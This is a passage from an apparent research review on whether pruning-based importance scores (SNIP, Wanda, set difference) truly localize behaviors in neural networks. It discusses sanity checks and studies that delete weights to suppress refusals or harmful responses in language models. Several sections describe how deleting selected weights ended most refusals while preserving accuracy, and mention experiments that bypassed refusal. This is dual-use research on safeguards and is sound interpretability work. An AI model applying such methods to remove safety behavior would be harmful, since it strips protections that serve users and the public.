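Subramanian and colleagues tried to change OLMo-1B efficiently by training only its top-ranked weights, in sets of 100 to 8,192, and freezing everything else. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to about 25%, whatever the size of the set. Training the immediate neighbors of these weights as well did not help. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.18%.

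The random result comes from a single run on one model. The paper is also unclear about which weights made up the top-ranked sets. Its methods section describes a ranking by size, but its limitations section refers to the positions Yu and colleagues published. Yu and colleagues list only two such positions for OLMo-1B, so a set of thousands must consist almost entirely of other weights, most likely just large ones. All the training runs used the same learning rate, so steps that were too big for these weights may have caused some of the damage.

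Even so, a weight's importance, size and trainability clearly don't always go together. A model can lose thousands of very large weights with little harm, yet collapse when it loses a single weight that is smaller than some of them. Training weights picked at random can work better than training weights picked for their rank. Showing that deleting some weights breaks a behavior therefore doesn't establish that those weights are a good place to edit or protect it.

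Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment shows the same gap for refusals. Fine-tuning eroded them even when about two-thirds of the model's weights were frozen.

### Subtracting the weights that general text needs

When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scored weights for refusal, the model's average accuracy on six tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tasks offer two options and three offer four. Wei and colleagues suggest that such deletions can leave a model unable to write grammatically, which would also stop it from refusing.

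To address this, they used set difference, taking the top-scored weights for refusals and dropping every weight that also scored near the top on ordinary instructions. This left less than 3% of the weights. Deleting this remaining set ended most refusals, and accuracy stayed above 0.5.

That is far more selective than deleting the top scorers, but the side effects were larger than they appear from the raw accuracy scores. For the sets that ended most ordinary refusals, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.53. Guessing would score 0.375, so the model lost roughly a quarter to a third of its above-chance accuracy on these tasks. Smaller sets reduced accuracy less, in some cases almost not at all, but they left most ordinary refusals in place and mainly weakened the model's resistance to deliberate attacks.

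Wei and colleagues also tried selecting attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) by training a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for about half the heads. Deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers was less selective than deleting the set-difference weights. Evidently, many heads carry information about harmfulness, and refusal does not depend on all of them.

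The same approach worked for a very different ability, grade-school math. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Wanda to score weights on math problems in five models with one to eight billion weights. Deleting the top scorers destroyed math performance, but also reading comprehension and general knowledge. When they excluded weights that also scored high on non-math text, deleting the remaining top scorers still destroyed math performance, but harmed other abilities about as much as deleting the same number of random weights.

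Research on fine-tuning gives reason to doubt that the two sets of weights can be cleanly separated. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in weight space that belong to safety alone. For five models, they computed how safety training had changed the weights and extracted the main directions of that change. They then fine-tuned the safe models on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered mainly for the harmful training. When they instead trained on a mixture of math and harmful data and removed these directions from the change, harmfulness and math ability fell together.

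These results are compatible with the set differences. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions in which training had changed the weights most, without first subtracting those that other abilities use. Wei and colleagues subtracted those and found both directions and individual weights whose removal weakened refusals with little loss of accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that much of what supports refusal is shared with other abilities, but that a smaller part is separable enough to damage selectively.

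### What a set difference can show

A weight that remains after set difference scored near the top on the behavior data but not on the one general dataset used for comparison. Calling it specific to refusal implies that the model uses it for nothing else, which is a much stronger claim.

The cutoff creates part of the difference between the two sets of weights. Suppose a researcher compares the top 10% of weights for refusals with the top 10% for general text. A weight that ranks in the top 9% for refusals and the top 11% for general text is counted as refusal-specific, even though it matters almost equally for both.

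The general data also cover only some of what a model can do. A weight that the model needs for Swahili or chess notation won't necessarily score high on a sample of English instructions. The size of the sample matters too. When Christ and colleagues computed the scores from one math example and one non-math example instead of 500 of each, deleting the selected weights did more damage to other abilities.

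The scores can miss a weight's rare uses even when the data include them, because they are averages. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 5 on one example in a thousand and leaves the others unchanged, the average increase is 0.005. A weight whose deletion raises the loss by 0.01 on every example would rank higher. The procedure could classify the second weight as general and the first as specific to refusal, even though one kind of ordinary request depends heavily on the first.

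Set difference also makes the opposite error of dropping weights that refusal needs when other abilities need them too. To refuse to help with fraud, a model has to recognize fraud, and it may use the same weights to summarize a news report about a fraud trial. Refusal depends on those weights, but subtracting the general set leaves them out of the count. Wei and colleagues conclude from their selected sets that the regions critical for safety are sparse, at about 3% of the weights. That figure covers only what was left after they discarded the shared weights, and it depends on where they set the two cutoffs, so it does not estimate how much of the model refusal uses.

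### Thresholds chosen by the result

Researchers often choose those cutoffs after seeing the results. Wei and colleagues searched a grid of combinations and listed the ones that did best at ending refusals while preserving accuracy. Christ and colleagues tried eight proportions, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the best-performing one in each comparison.

Picking the best of several settings therefore tends to overstate how well that setting works. Christ and colleagues measured math ability on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. If eight settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would look about five points better than it really was. The overstatement is probably smaller, because the researchers tested all eight settings on the same problems and averaged over five samples of calibration data. An error of this size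 can't explain a complete loss of math ability, but it could matter for smaller effects, such as some of the gains they report from slightly enlarging the selected weights instead of deleting them.

A bigger concern is that the apparent selectivity may come partly from the search rather than the score. If researchers try many candidate sets of weights and keep those that stop the behavior while preserving accuracy, those sets will look selective even if the score is only loosely related to the behavior. The deletion results still show that a small set with these effects exists. They are weaker evidence that SNIP or Wanda picks out the weights a behavior depends on, because someone using the score alone would not have known which cutoffs to use.

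It would help to choose the cutoffs on one half of the prompts and tasks and report results on the other half. Any random sets used for comparison should get the same number of attempts.

A similar problem arises when researchers use the same data to filter weights and to measure side effects. Christ and colleagues used a reading test and a general-knowledge test for both purposes. They ran the filter with each test separately and measured performance on both, so each run included one test that the filter had not used. But a filter built from reading passages may protect the skills needed for a knowledge quiz without protecting translation or storytelling, which they did not measure.

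### Damage that averages hide

The usual check on a set difference, average accuracy on a few benchmarks, can miss the same rare uses that the filter misses. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* measured this problem in image classifiers. Pruning 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection only from 76.68% to 75.02%. But on 372 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the significance level used. The losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

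Language models show the same pattern. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, models pruned with Wanda kept much of their ability to classify text but mostly lost the ability to answer numerical questions. Even an unchanged score can be misleading, because newly wrong answers can cancel out newly right ones. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found this when it compared compressed models with the originals answer by answer.

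The format of the test matters too. Wen and colleagues took questions that the intact model could answer both in its own words and from a list of options. On 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions.

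Wei and colleagues measured general ability with six tasks, all of which ask the model to choose among given options. Their accuracy figures therefore do not show that the altered models could still write well. A model without its super weights can keep some of its multiple-choice accuracy even when it predicts or writes text very badly. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. In Wesel's experiment, Qwen3-MoE still beat guessing on a multiple-choice test when its written answers had turned into strings of repeated symbols.

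Perplexity can also miss damage to rarely used knowledge, because common patterns dominate ordinary text. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) examines models that store their activations with fewer digits. Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%, and fell most for rarely seen facts.

### Fragile behaviors and localized behaviors

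If some abilities break more easily than others, a model can lose one ability and keep others even when the researcher hasn't deleted the weights specific to it. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or zeroing random weights, and three were standard compression methods, including Wanda. They tracked 16 short-answer tasks as the damage increased. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage (median correlation 0.90). The order under compression was also close to the order under random damage (median correlation 0.875).

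The first tasks to fail were those where the intact model only slightly preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. In factual recall tasks, the model lost facts with rare answers first. Producing an answer was more fragile than choosing one from a list.

Wang and Bagci model the share of an ability that survives damage as e^(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. Suppose choosing from a list has a fragility of 1 and random damage leaves 80% of that ability. After the same damage, a task with a fragility of 3 would keep 0.8³, or 51%. The most fragile format they tested, writing the answer twice with a comma in between, had a median fragility about eight times that of choosing, so it would keep only about 17%. A researcher who saw one ability at 80% and another at 17% might conclude that the deleted weights were specific to the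 second ability, even though the damage was random.

The comparison between refusals and benchmark accuracy is open to this objection because the model has to write a refusal but only has to choose an answer on the benchmarks. Wei and colleagues report that both safety and accuracy declined when they removed larger numbers of weights at random, so refusal is somewhat fragile in itself. Wang and Bagci did not test refusals, though, and they used Wanda in the ordinary way, removing the lowest-scoring weights. The shared order they found also did not hold for longer answers, such as step-by-step reasoning and code. A researcher therefore cannot use their results to predict how easily refusals break, and has to measure that in the model under study by deleting random sets of weights of the same size and testing refusals and other abilities in the same answer format.

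## Shuffling, inverting and randomizing the scores as sanity checks

Comparing selected weights with a random set of the same size depends on how the random set is drawn. Suppose SNIP selects most of its weights from one small matrix. A random set drawn from the whole model will differ both in which weights it contains and in how they are spread across matrices. If deleting the two sets has different effects, either difference could be the reason. In 2020, two groups of pruning researchers separated these explanations by testing whether well-known scores chose individual weights better than chance.

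Both groups studied pruning at initialization, which means scoring the random weights of an untrained network, removing those with low scores, and then training the rest. SNIP was designed for this, as were two later methods, GraSP and SynFlow. GraSP is meant to keep the gradient large after pruning so that the network learns quickly. SynFlow uses no data and scores a weight by the strength of all the paths through the network that include it.

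### Five checks

Each check changes one part of a pruning method and repeats the rest of the experiment. A method passes if the change lowers the final accuracy, because that part must then have contributed to the accuracy.

| Check | Procedure | Meaning if accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Remove as many weights from each layer as the method did, but at random positions | Only the number removed per layer mattered |
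| Reinitialize | Keep the selected positions, but draw new random starting values before training | The selection did not depend on the values the weights had when scored |
| Invert | Remove the highest-scoring weights and keep the lowest | The order of the scores was not useful |
| Corrupt the data | Compute the scores on scrambled images with random labels, then train on real data | The data contributed nothing useful to the scores |
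| Random selection with set counts | Fix the number of weights to keep in each layer, by a formula or by copying another method, and choose them at random | The method's scores are unnecessary once the counts are known |

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 weights in its first layer and 100,000 in its second, and a method keeps 500 in the first and 2,000 in the second. Shuffling the scores within each layer still keeps 500 and 2,000 weights, but in random positions. Choosing 2,500 weights at random from the whole network would leave only about 25 in the first layer, and the network might do badly for that reason alone.

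Inversion has a similar flaw when a method ranks all the weights in the network together. Keeping the lowest-scoring weights would leave very few in the first layer, so accuracy could fall even if the method's ranking within each layer were no better than chance.

### SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow before training

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran the shuffle, reinitialization and inversion checks on image classifiers. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, and, for a smaller set of checks, ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ran each experiment with three or five random seeds. Their benchmark was to train the whole network, remove its smallest weights and retrain the rest. The table gives the largest share of weights each method could remove from two of the networks without lowering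 accuracy.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection before training | 20% | 20% |
| SynFlow before training | 59% | 79% |
| SNIP before training | 59% | 89.3% |
| Magnitude after training | 93.1% | 96.5% |

The benchmark could remove 73.8% of the weights from ResNet-20 and 67.2% from ResNet-50 without losing accuracy. On these networks, no method that pruned before training matched full accuracy at any sparsity where random selection did not.

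SNIP's large advantage over random selection in the table came from how many weights it removed from each layer, and its choice of weights within a layer added nothing measurable. The random selection removed about the same share of every layer. When Frankle and colleagues shuffled which weights SNIP removed within each layer, accuracy did not fall. The same was true of GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning before training. All four methods also did just as well with new starting values for the weights.

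A score for individual weights can work even if it contains information only about layers, as magnitude pruning before training shows. Each layer's starting weights are random, with a typical size that depends on how many connections each unit has. Ranking all the weights by size therefore removes more weights from layers with smaller starting weights. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer starting weights of the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random selection.

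Shuffling sometimes helped SynFlow. SynFlow tends to remove whole units, because removing some of a unit's connections leaves the others on fewer paths and lowers their scores. At the highest sparsity the benchmark could match, it had removed 31% of the units in ResNet-20 and 69% of those in ResNet-18. Shuffling which connections were removed within each layer, without changing how many, reduced these figures to 1% and 3.5%. Shuffling also improved accuracy on both networks at still higher sparsities.

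Inverting the scores lowered accuracy for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude, but not for GraSP. Keeping the weights that GraSP ranked as worst for the gradient worked as well as keeping those it ranked as best. GraSP's scores can be positive or negative, and removing the weights with scores closest to zero improved its accuracy, so the size of a score was evidently more useful than its sign.

Frankle and colleagues also tried removing weights in 100 rounds instead of one, recomputing SNIP's scores each round. Accuracy hardly changed, and shuffling the scores still did not lower it.

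Even the number of weights kept in each layer is weak evidence of where the important weights are, because quite different distributions across layers worked about equally well. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP removed more than 60%, yet the best and worst of the early pruning methods differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy.

Frankle and colleagues wrote in their first draft that these results undermine the stated justifications for SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. In the final version, they wrote only that it is unclear whether the methods work for the reasons their inventors gave. The milder wording fits the evidence better because the same scores behaved differently on trained networks.

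### The same checks after training

Frankle and colleagues also applied the methods to fully trained networks, retraining each one after pruning. Magnitude pruning now passed the shuffle check, meaning that it mattered which weights it removed within each layer. On ResNet-20, it could remove 73.8% of the weights without losing accuracy, but only 49% when they shuffled the selection.

SNIP's own selection did slightly better than the shuffled one on ResNet-20 and clearly better on ResNet-18, but about the same on VGG-16. At the highest sparsities on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, some SNIP runs failed to train properly, which makes those comparisons less certain.

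They also pruned each network at many points during training, using one sparsity per network. Magnitude pruning became sensitive to the checks after about 5,000 training steps on ResNet-20, 10,000 on VGG-16 and 4,000 on ResNet-18, all within the first sixth of training. SNIP behaved much like magnitude pruning, so its failure before training is not inherent in its formula. But the VGG-16 result shows that SNIP may not beat a shuffle on every trained network, at least when the network is retrained after pruning.

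### Scrambled data and random tickets

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* and added the corrupted-data check. They call the part of an untrained network that survives pruning a "ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis that some of these parts can be trained to full accuracy on their own. They tested SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery ticket method, which trains the full network, keeps only the largest weights, and resets them to their starting values.

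They corrupted the data by shuffling the pixels of every image and assigning labels at random. They used each method to select weights with this data, then trained the selected weights on real CIFAR-10 images. The resulting networks were as accurate as those selected with real data. Shuffling the selected positions within each layer did not lower accuracy either.

If only the number of weights kept in each layer matters, a simple formula might replace the scores. Su and colleagues noticed that all three methods kept a smaller share of the weights in later layers. For ResNets, they made the share kept in layer *l* of an *L*-layer network proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except in the output layer, where they kept 30%. In a ten-layer network, the first layer keeps about 2.6 times the share that the fifth does (110 to 42). They then chose the weights within each layer at random.

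The table shows accuracy for ResNet-32 after removing 98% of the weights.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 94.62% | 74.57% | 62.92% |
| Lottery ticket | 88.92% | 60.22% | not reported |
| SNIP | 87.94% | 47.97% | 32.09% |
| GraSP | 89.21% | 59.25% | 39.43% |
| Random, with counts from the formula | 89.10% | 60.11% | 43.93% |

Random selection roughly matched the best method on the first two datasets and clearly won on the third. SNIP did badly at this sparsity because it can leave some layers with very few weights. Random selection did not always win. On Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-19, for instance, it reached 55.87%, while GraSP reached 57.08%. Su and colleagues also designed the formula after looking at the layer counts of the methods it replaced, so it is partly based on those methods.

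They found one method that seemed to pass, which prunes a trained network by magnitude and retrains it from its learned values. At 95% sparsity on ResNet-32, accuracy was 93.02%. It fell to 92.03% when they used half the data in the pruning step and to 91.29% when they shuffled the values of the surviving weights. This shuffle left the selected positions unchanged, so the resulting drop shows that the learned values were useful. It is weaker evidence that the method chose the right positions than the shuffle Frankle and colleagues ran on trained networks, which moved the positions themselves.

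Random selection can be hard to beat, especially in big networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained randomly pruned networks of many depths and widths. In one setup, they kept as many weights in each layer as SNIP would, but chose them at random. With small networks such as ResNet-20, removing even 10% or 20% of the weights usually lowered accuracy. With the deeper ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, they could remove 60–70% and still match the full network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 did better than the full version.

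They also point out that earlier results for random pruning conflict. In one study, randomly pruned networks matched full accuracy with 20% of their weights, while Frankle and colleagues needed about 80%. Layer counts, architecture and training settings could all contribute to the difference. A report of beating "random" weights is therefore hard to interpret unless it explains how those weights were chosen.

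### A selection method that passes

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, showed that a fast method can choose specific weights in a network that has hardly been trained, which had been unclear for several years. Their method, Concrete Ticket Search, holds the weights fixed and uses optimization to search for a set that works well together, instead of scoring each weight separately. In the best version, the pruned network's predictions must stay close to the full network's.

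On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, shuffling the selection within layers or inverting it clearly lowered the final accuracy. A version of the method that searched before any training also passed the reinitialization check. The method removed about the same share of each layer as other methods did, which is further evidence that its advantage came from the particular weights it chose.

With 98.56% of ResNet-20's weights removed, Concrete Ticket Search reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow, 67.73% for SNIP and 62.59% for GraSP. Timing may explain some of this gap, because the search started after 7.5 passes through the training data, while the other three methods pruned before training. A much slower method, which repeatedly trains the network and removes its smallest weights, reached 80.90%.

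Arora and Teuscher blame the weakness of SNIP and GraSP on scoring each weight separately, which ignores how weights interact. To test this, they measured how well each method met its own objective immediately after pruning. SNIP is supposed to keep the loss close to its original value, but on an untrained VGG-16 it rarely did this better than simple baselines such as removing the smallest weights. Its scores failed to predict the effect of removing many weights together, even before later training could affect the result. The shortfall was greatest at very high sparsities. A localization study that deletes 1% of the weights involves far fewer interactions, but earlier examples showed that even two weights can interact strongly.

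### How well the immediate loss predicts later accuracy

All these experiments use accuracy after further training to evaluate a selection. Feng and colleagues found that the loss right after pruning barely predicts this accuracy. They pruned the same network in many ways, recorded the training loss right after each pruning, then retrained each version and measured its test accuracy.

They summarized the relationship between loss right after pruning and final accuracy with Kendall's correlation, which compares every pair of pruned networks. It is −1 if the network with the lower loss always ends up more accurate, 0 if there is no relationship, and +1 if it always ends up less accurate. In a tiny digit classifier, the correlation was −0.60 with 20% of the first layer's filters removed, but +0.24 with 80% removed. For larger networks with half of each layer's filters removed, it was 0.02 for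 ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. For VGG-19, 71.2% of about 1,000 random selections ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss right after pruning.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They pruned a vision transformer in ten ways, and in 26 of the 45 pairs, the network with the lower loss right after pruning had the lower final accuracy. The ten losses were between 6.98 and 7.07, and a classifier that gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability would have a loss of 6.91. All ten networks were doing no better than guessing, so the small differences between their losses could hardly predict anything. For a model that answers questions about images, they compared only four pruned versions, whose final scores were within half a point of each other.

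The results for the convolutional networks still make it risky to apply the shuffle results directly to localization, which involves no retraining. A selection could predict immediate damage well and still be no better than a shuffled one after retraining has repaired that damage. Feng and colleagues exempt pruning without retraining from their conclusion because methods based on estimated changes in loss do beat ranking by magnitude in that setting.

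### A similar test for image explanations

Researchers had already randomized models to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

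After several layers had been given random weights, a bird in the photograph was still visible in maps that multiply the gradient by the input, because the photograph is one of the two factors. The maps' absolute values still correlated with those of the original, but the correlation between signed values dropped to about zero almost immediately. A SNIP score is also a product, of a weight and its gradient. Two absolute SNIP rankings computed on different data can therefore look alike simply because both include the weight's size, so their similarity does not show that both identify the weights a behavior depends on.

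Later researchers questioned how much the randomization test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly agreed with the original, finding that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomized weights. But *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the test, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another, so whether SNIP passes or fails on image classifiers can't settle how it behaves on refusals in a language model.

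### Applying the checks to a trained language model

The results from untrained networks do not refute a claim that SNIP has found the weights behind refusal in a trained language model. Before training, all the weights in a layer are random draws, and training can probably build what the network needs from whichever connections remain. After training, particular weights can be very hard to replace, as the super weights show. Localization studies also delete a small group of high-scoring weights, while most of the experiments above deleted low-scoring weights that made up a large majority of the network.

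Layer counts remain a problem, however. Suppose a team deletes 10,000 high-scoring weights, 8,000 of them in one early matrix, and refusals fall from 95% to 10%. Deleting 10,000 random weights from the whole model leaves refusals at 94%. But deleting 8,000 random weights from the same early matrix, and 2,000 from the other matrices in the original proportions, lowers refusals to 15%. In that case the scores identify a sensitive matrix, but using them to choose weights within it adds almost nothing to the effect. Only a control that deletes the same number of weights from each matrix would reveal this.

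How much this control matters depends on how the researchers selected the weights. Shapira and colleagues' percentile ranks already spread the selection evenly over the matrices, so a random draw from the whole model would have similar counts in each matrix. Ranking raw SNIP scores across the whole model can concentrate the selection heavily in a few matrices. A set difference can do the same, even if the original selection took the same share of every row, because removing the weights that are also important for general text may take many more from some matrices than from others.

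Doing better than a shuffle within each matrix still does not show that the individual weights matter. Frankle and colleagues point out that a method that passes this test may have found whole units. Wanda may also have found input channels, because the data affect its scores only through the size of each input. Shuffling the scores within each column would keep the number of selected weights per input channel the same. If this shuffle made no difference to refusals, the evidence would support a claim about those channels, but not about particular weights.

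Inverting the ranking is less useful for Wanda and absolute SNIP scores. The lowest-scoring 1% of weights are mostly tiny or have very small inputs or gradients, so deleting them will usually do little, and deleting almost any other selection would do more damage. Inversion is more informative for signed SNIP scores, because if deleting the weights at one end of the ranking makes refusals less likely, deleting those at the other end should make them more likely. Reinitialization has no direct equivalent here, because giving a trained model new random weights would erase the behavior.

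The corrupted-data check is easy to adapt for set difference. The researchers could pool the refusals and ordinary answers, split them at random into two groups, and run the same selection as if one group were the refusals. Repeating this many times would show how many weights the procedure selects when the groups don't differ in behavior. The researchers could then delete equal numbers of the weights selected using the real and random splits. If both deletions reduced refusals by about the same amount, the contrast between refusals and ordinary answers would have contributed little to the selection, even if deleting the selected weights had a large effect.

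## Removing the selected weights and comparing with matched controls

An importance score predicts the effect of deleting a weight, so researchers can test it by deleting the selected weights and seeing how the model's behavior changes. They also have to delete other sets of weights for comparison, because the behavior might have failed whichever weights they removed.

Orgad and colleagues have run the fullest set of such comparisons, in a search for the weights that language models use to write harmful responses. They scored every weight by signed SNIP on 412 harmful responses and by absolute SNIP on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. They deleted the weights that ranked near the top for harmful responses but not for ordinary text, a procedure they call B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning). They removed about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in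 a model with eight billion.

They chose the two cutoffs using 100 further requests, looking for the highest accuracy on trivia questions among settings that nearly eliminated harmful responses. They ran their main tests on separate requests, which avoids much of the overstatement that comes from reporting the best of many settings on the same data used to choose it.

### What the deletion did

Orgad and colleagues measured harmfulness with an automated grader that scores each response from 0 to 1. A response scores high only if it complies with the request and contains specific, relevant information. Intact models refuse most harmful requests, so in many tests the researchers bypassed refusal to find out what the models could still write.

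| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | After deletion | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognized as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests mistaken for harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
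| Average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The harmfulness figures in the table come from the same collection of requests that supplied the selection data. In the hardest test on the separate collection, deletion lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. On the same test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 after deletion and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46, so a good deal of the behavior survived in two of the three models. Summary scores on five other kinds of test fell by between 32% and more than 99%.

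Removing the weights modestly reduced the models' general ability. Random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks would score about 0.375. Measured above that baseline, Llama lost about a fifth of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-14B about a seventh. Across a wider set of benchmarks, instruction following declined the most. Orgad and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the altered models had started refusing too often.

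When the altered models could not refuse, they often responded to harmful requests with incoherent or repetitive text. Removing a model's super weights would also produce such text, but on every topic. These models answered trivia questions about as coherently as before, so the deletion had not simply destroyed their ability to write.

### Random weights and next-ranked weights

For their random control, Orgad and colleagues sorted the weights B-TAP had deleted from each matrix into 20 groups by size, then drew the same number of other weights from each group in the same matrix. If a group ran out, they drew from the neighboring ones. Shapira and colleagues use nearly the same design, with ten size groups per matrix. Deleting the random sets changed neither harmfulness nor general ability in any of the three models.

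This rules out the number of weights removed, their spread across matrices, and their size as explanations for the effect of the targeted deletion. Matching within each matrix also deals with the problem that layer shuffles revealed in untrained networks.

But a random deletion this small was likely to do nothing, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, because very few single weights matter much. Almost any set of influential weights would do more damage than a random one, even if those weights had nothing to do with harmful responses. The control therefore shows that the choice of weights matters, but not whether the selected weights matter more for harmful responses than for other behaviors.

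In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. They used importance scores to select the parts of each model that mattered most for each task. They deleted each selected set and, separately, a random set of the same size with the same mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They measured necessity as accuracy after random deletion minus accuracy after targeted deletion, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if the intact model gets 80% right, random deletion leaves 70% and targeted deletion leaves 30%, necessity is (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5.

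Most of the sets passed this test. But when the sets consisted of whole heads and blocks, deleting another task's set damaged performance on a task nearly as much as deleting its own set. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. When Li and Subramani selected individual units inside the feed-forward blocks, the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. Sets of smaller components can evidently be more specific to a task, which is encouraging for studies of single weights, though Li and Subramani did not test those.

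Random deletion can also lower performance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1% of units for various grammatical rules and replaced their activations with an average value. This lowered performance on the rules by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, about three-quarters as much. Reporting only the first number would greatly overstate the role of the selected units.

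In their second control, Orgad and colleagues used the same score but left the top-ranked weights in place and deleted a similar number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful responses, but less than deleting the top-ranked weights did. The difference was small in Llama and large in both Qwen models, and it grew as the tests became harder. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more than deleting the top-ranked weights did.

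This is better evidence for the score than the random control, because both sets contain influential weights. It suggests that the ranking is informative even near the top. It also shows that there is no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful responses and those that do not. The researchers chose the 0.001% cutoff and did not measure how many weights the behavior uses in total.

### Factual recall and other kinds of harm

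B-TAP's success with harmful responses would be less interesting if it could separate any ability from the rest of a model, so Orgad and colleagues also applied it to factual recall, using 1,000 trivia questions to select the weights. In all three models, harmful responses declined roughly in step with factual accuracy as they deleted more of these weights. They conclude that factual recall, unlike harmful responses, is not separable, so B-TAP does not cleanly separate every ability it targets.

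The choice of comparison weakens this conclusion. A harmful response scores high only if it contains specific information, so deleting weights that only recall facts should also lower the score. An ability that needs few facts, such as arithmetic or grammar, would have been a better test of damage to other abilities. The math results of Christ and colleagues also show that a pruning score can partly separate targets other than harmful responses.

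In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful responses depend on the same weights. They selected weights using requests from one category, such as malware, and excluded any requests that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Deleting those weights substantially reduced harmful responses in nearly every other category, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Deleting weights that captured only the vocabulary of malware should not have had this effect.

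The weights selected for different categories of harm also overlapped substantially with each other and hardly at all with the weights selected for trivia. That contrast is less convincing because it could come from differences in length and style. Answers to trivia questions are short, and harmful responses are often long sets of instructions. Harmless instructions of similar length would be a fairer comparison.

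An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title drops "unified" and describes the mechanism as "shared across harm types". The new wording fits the evidence better, since two behaviors can share important weights without having a single mechanism.

A model's training affects how well its harmful responses separate from its other abilities. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. When they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most five points, the largest reduction in harmfulness they found was 92% in Llama after this training and 47.5% before it.

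Orgad and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of training. For this comparison they disabled refusal and allowed a ten-point loss of trivia accuracy. After training on example conversations, deleting weights could reduce harmfulness by only 38.5%. After the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer better responses over worse ones, it could reduce harmfulness by 94.1%. Something in the later training apparently concentrates the behavior in fewer weights, though they caution that they did not control the training. Model size also mattered, as they could not separate the behavior at all in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. The claim that harmful responses depend on a small, separate set of weights is therefore false for some models.

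### Producing harm and recognizing it

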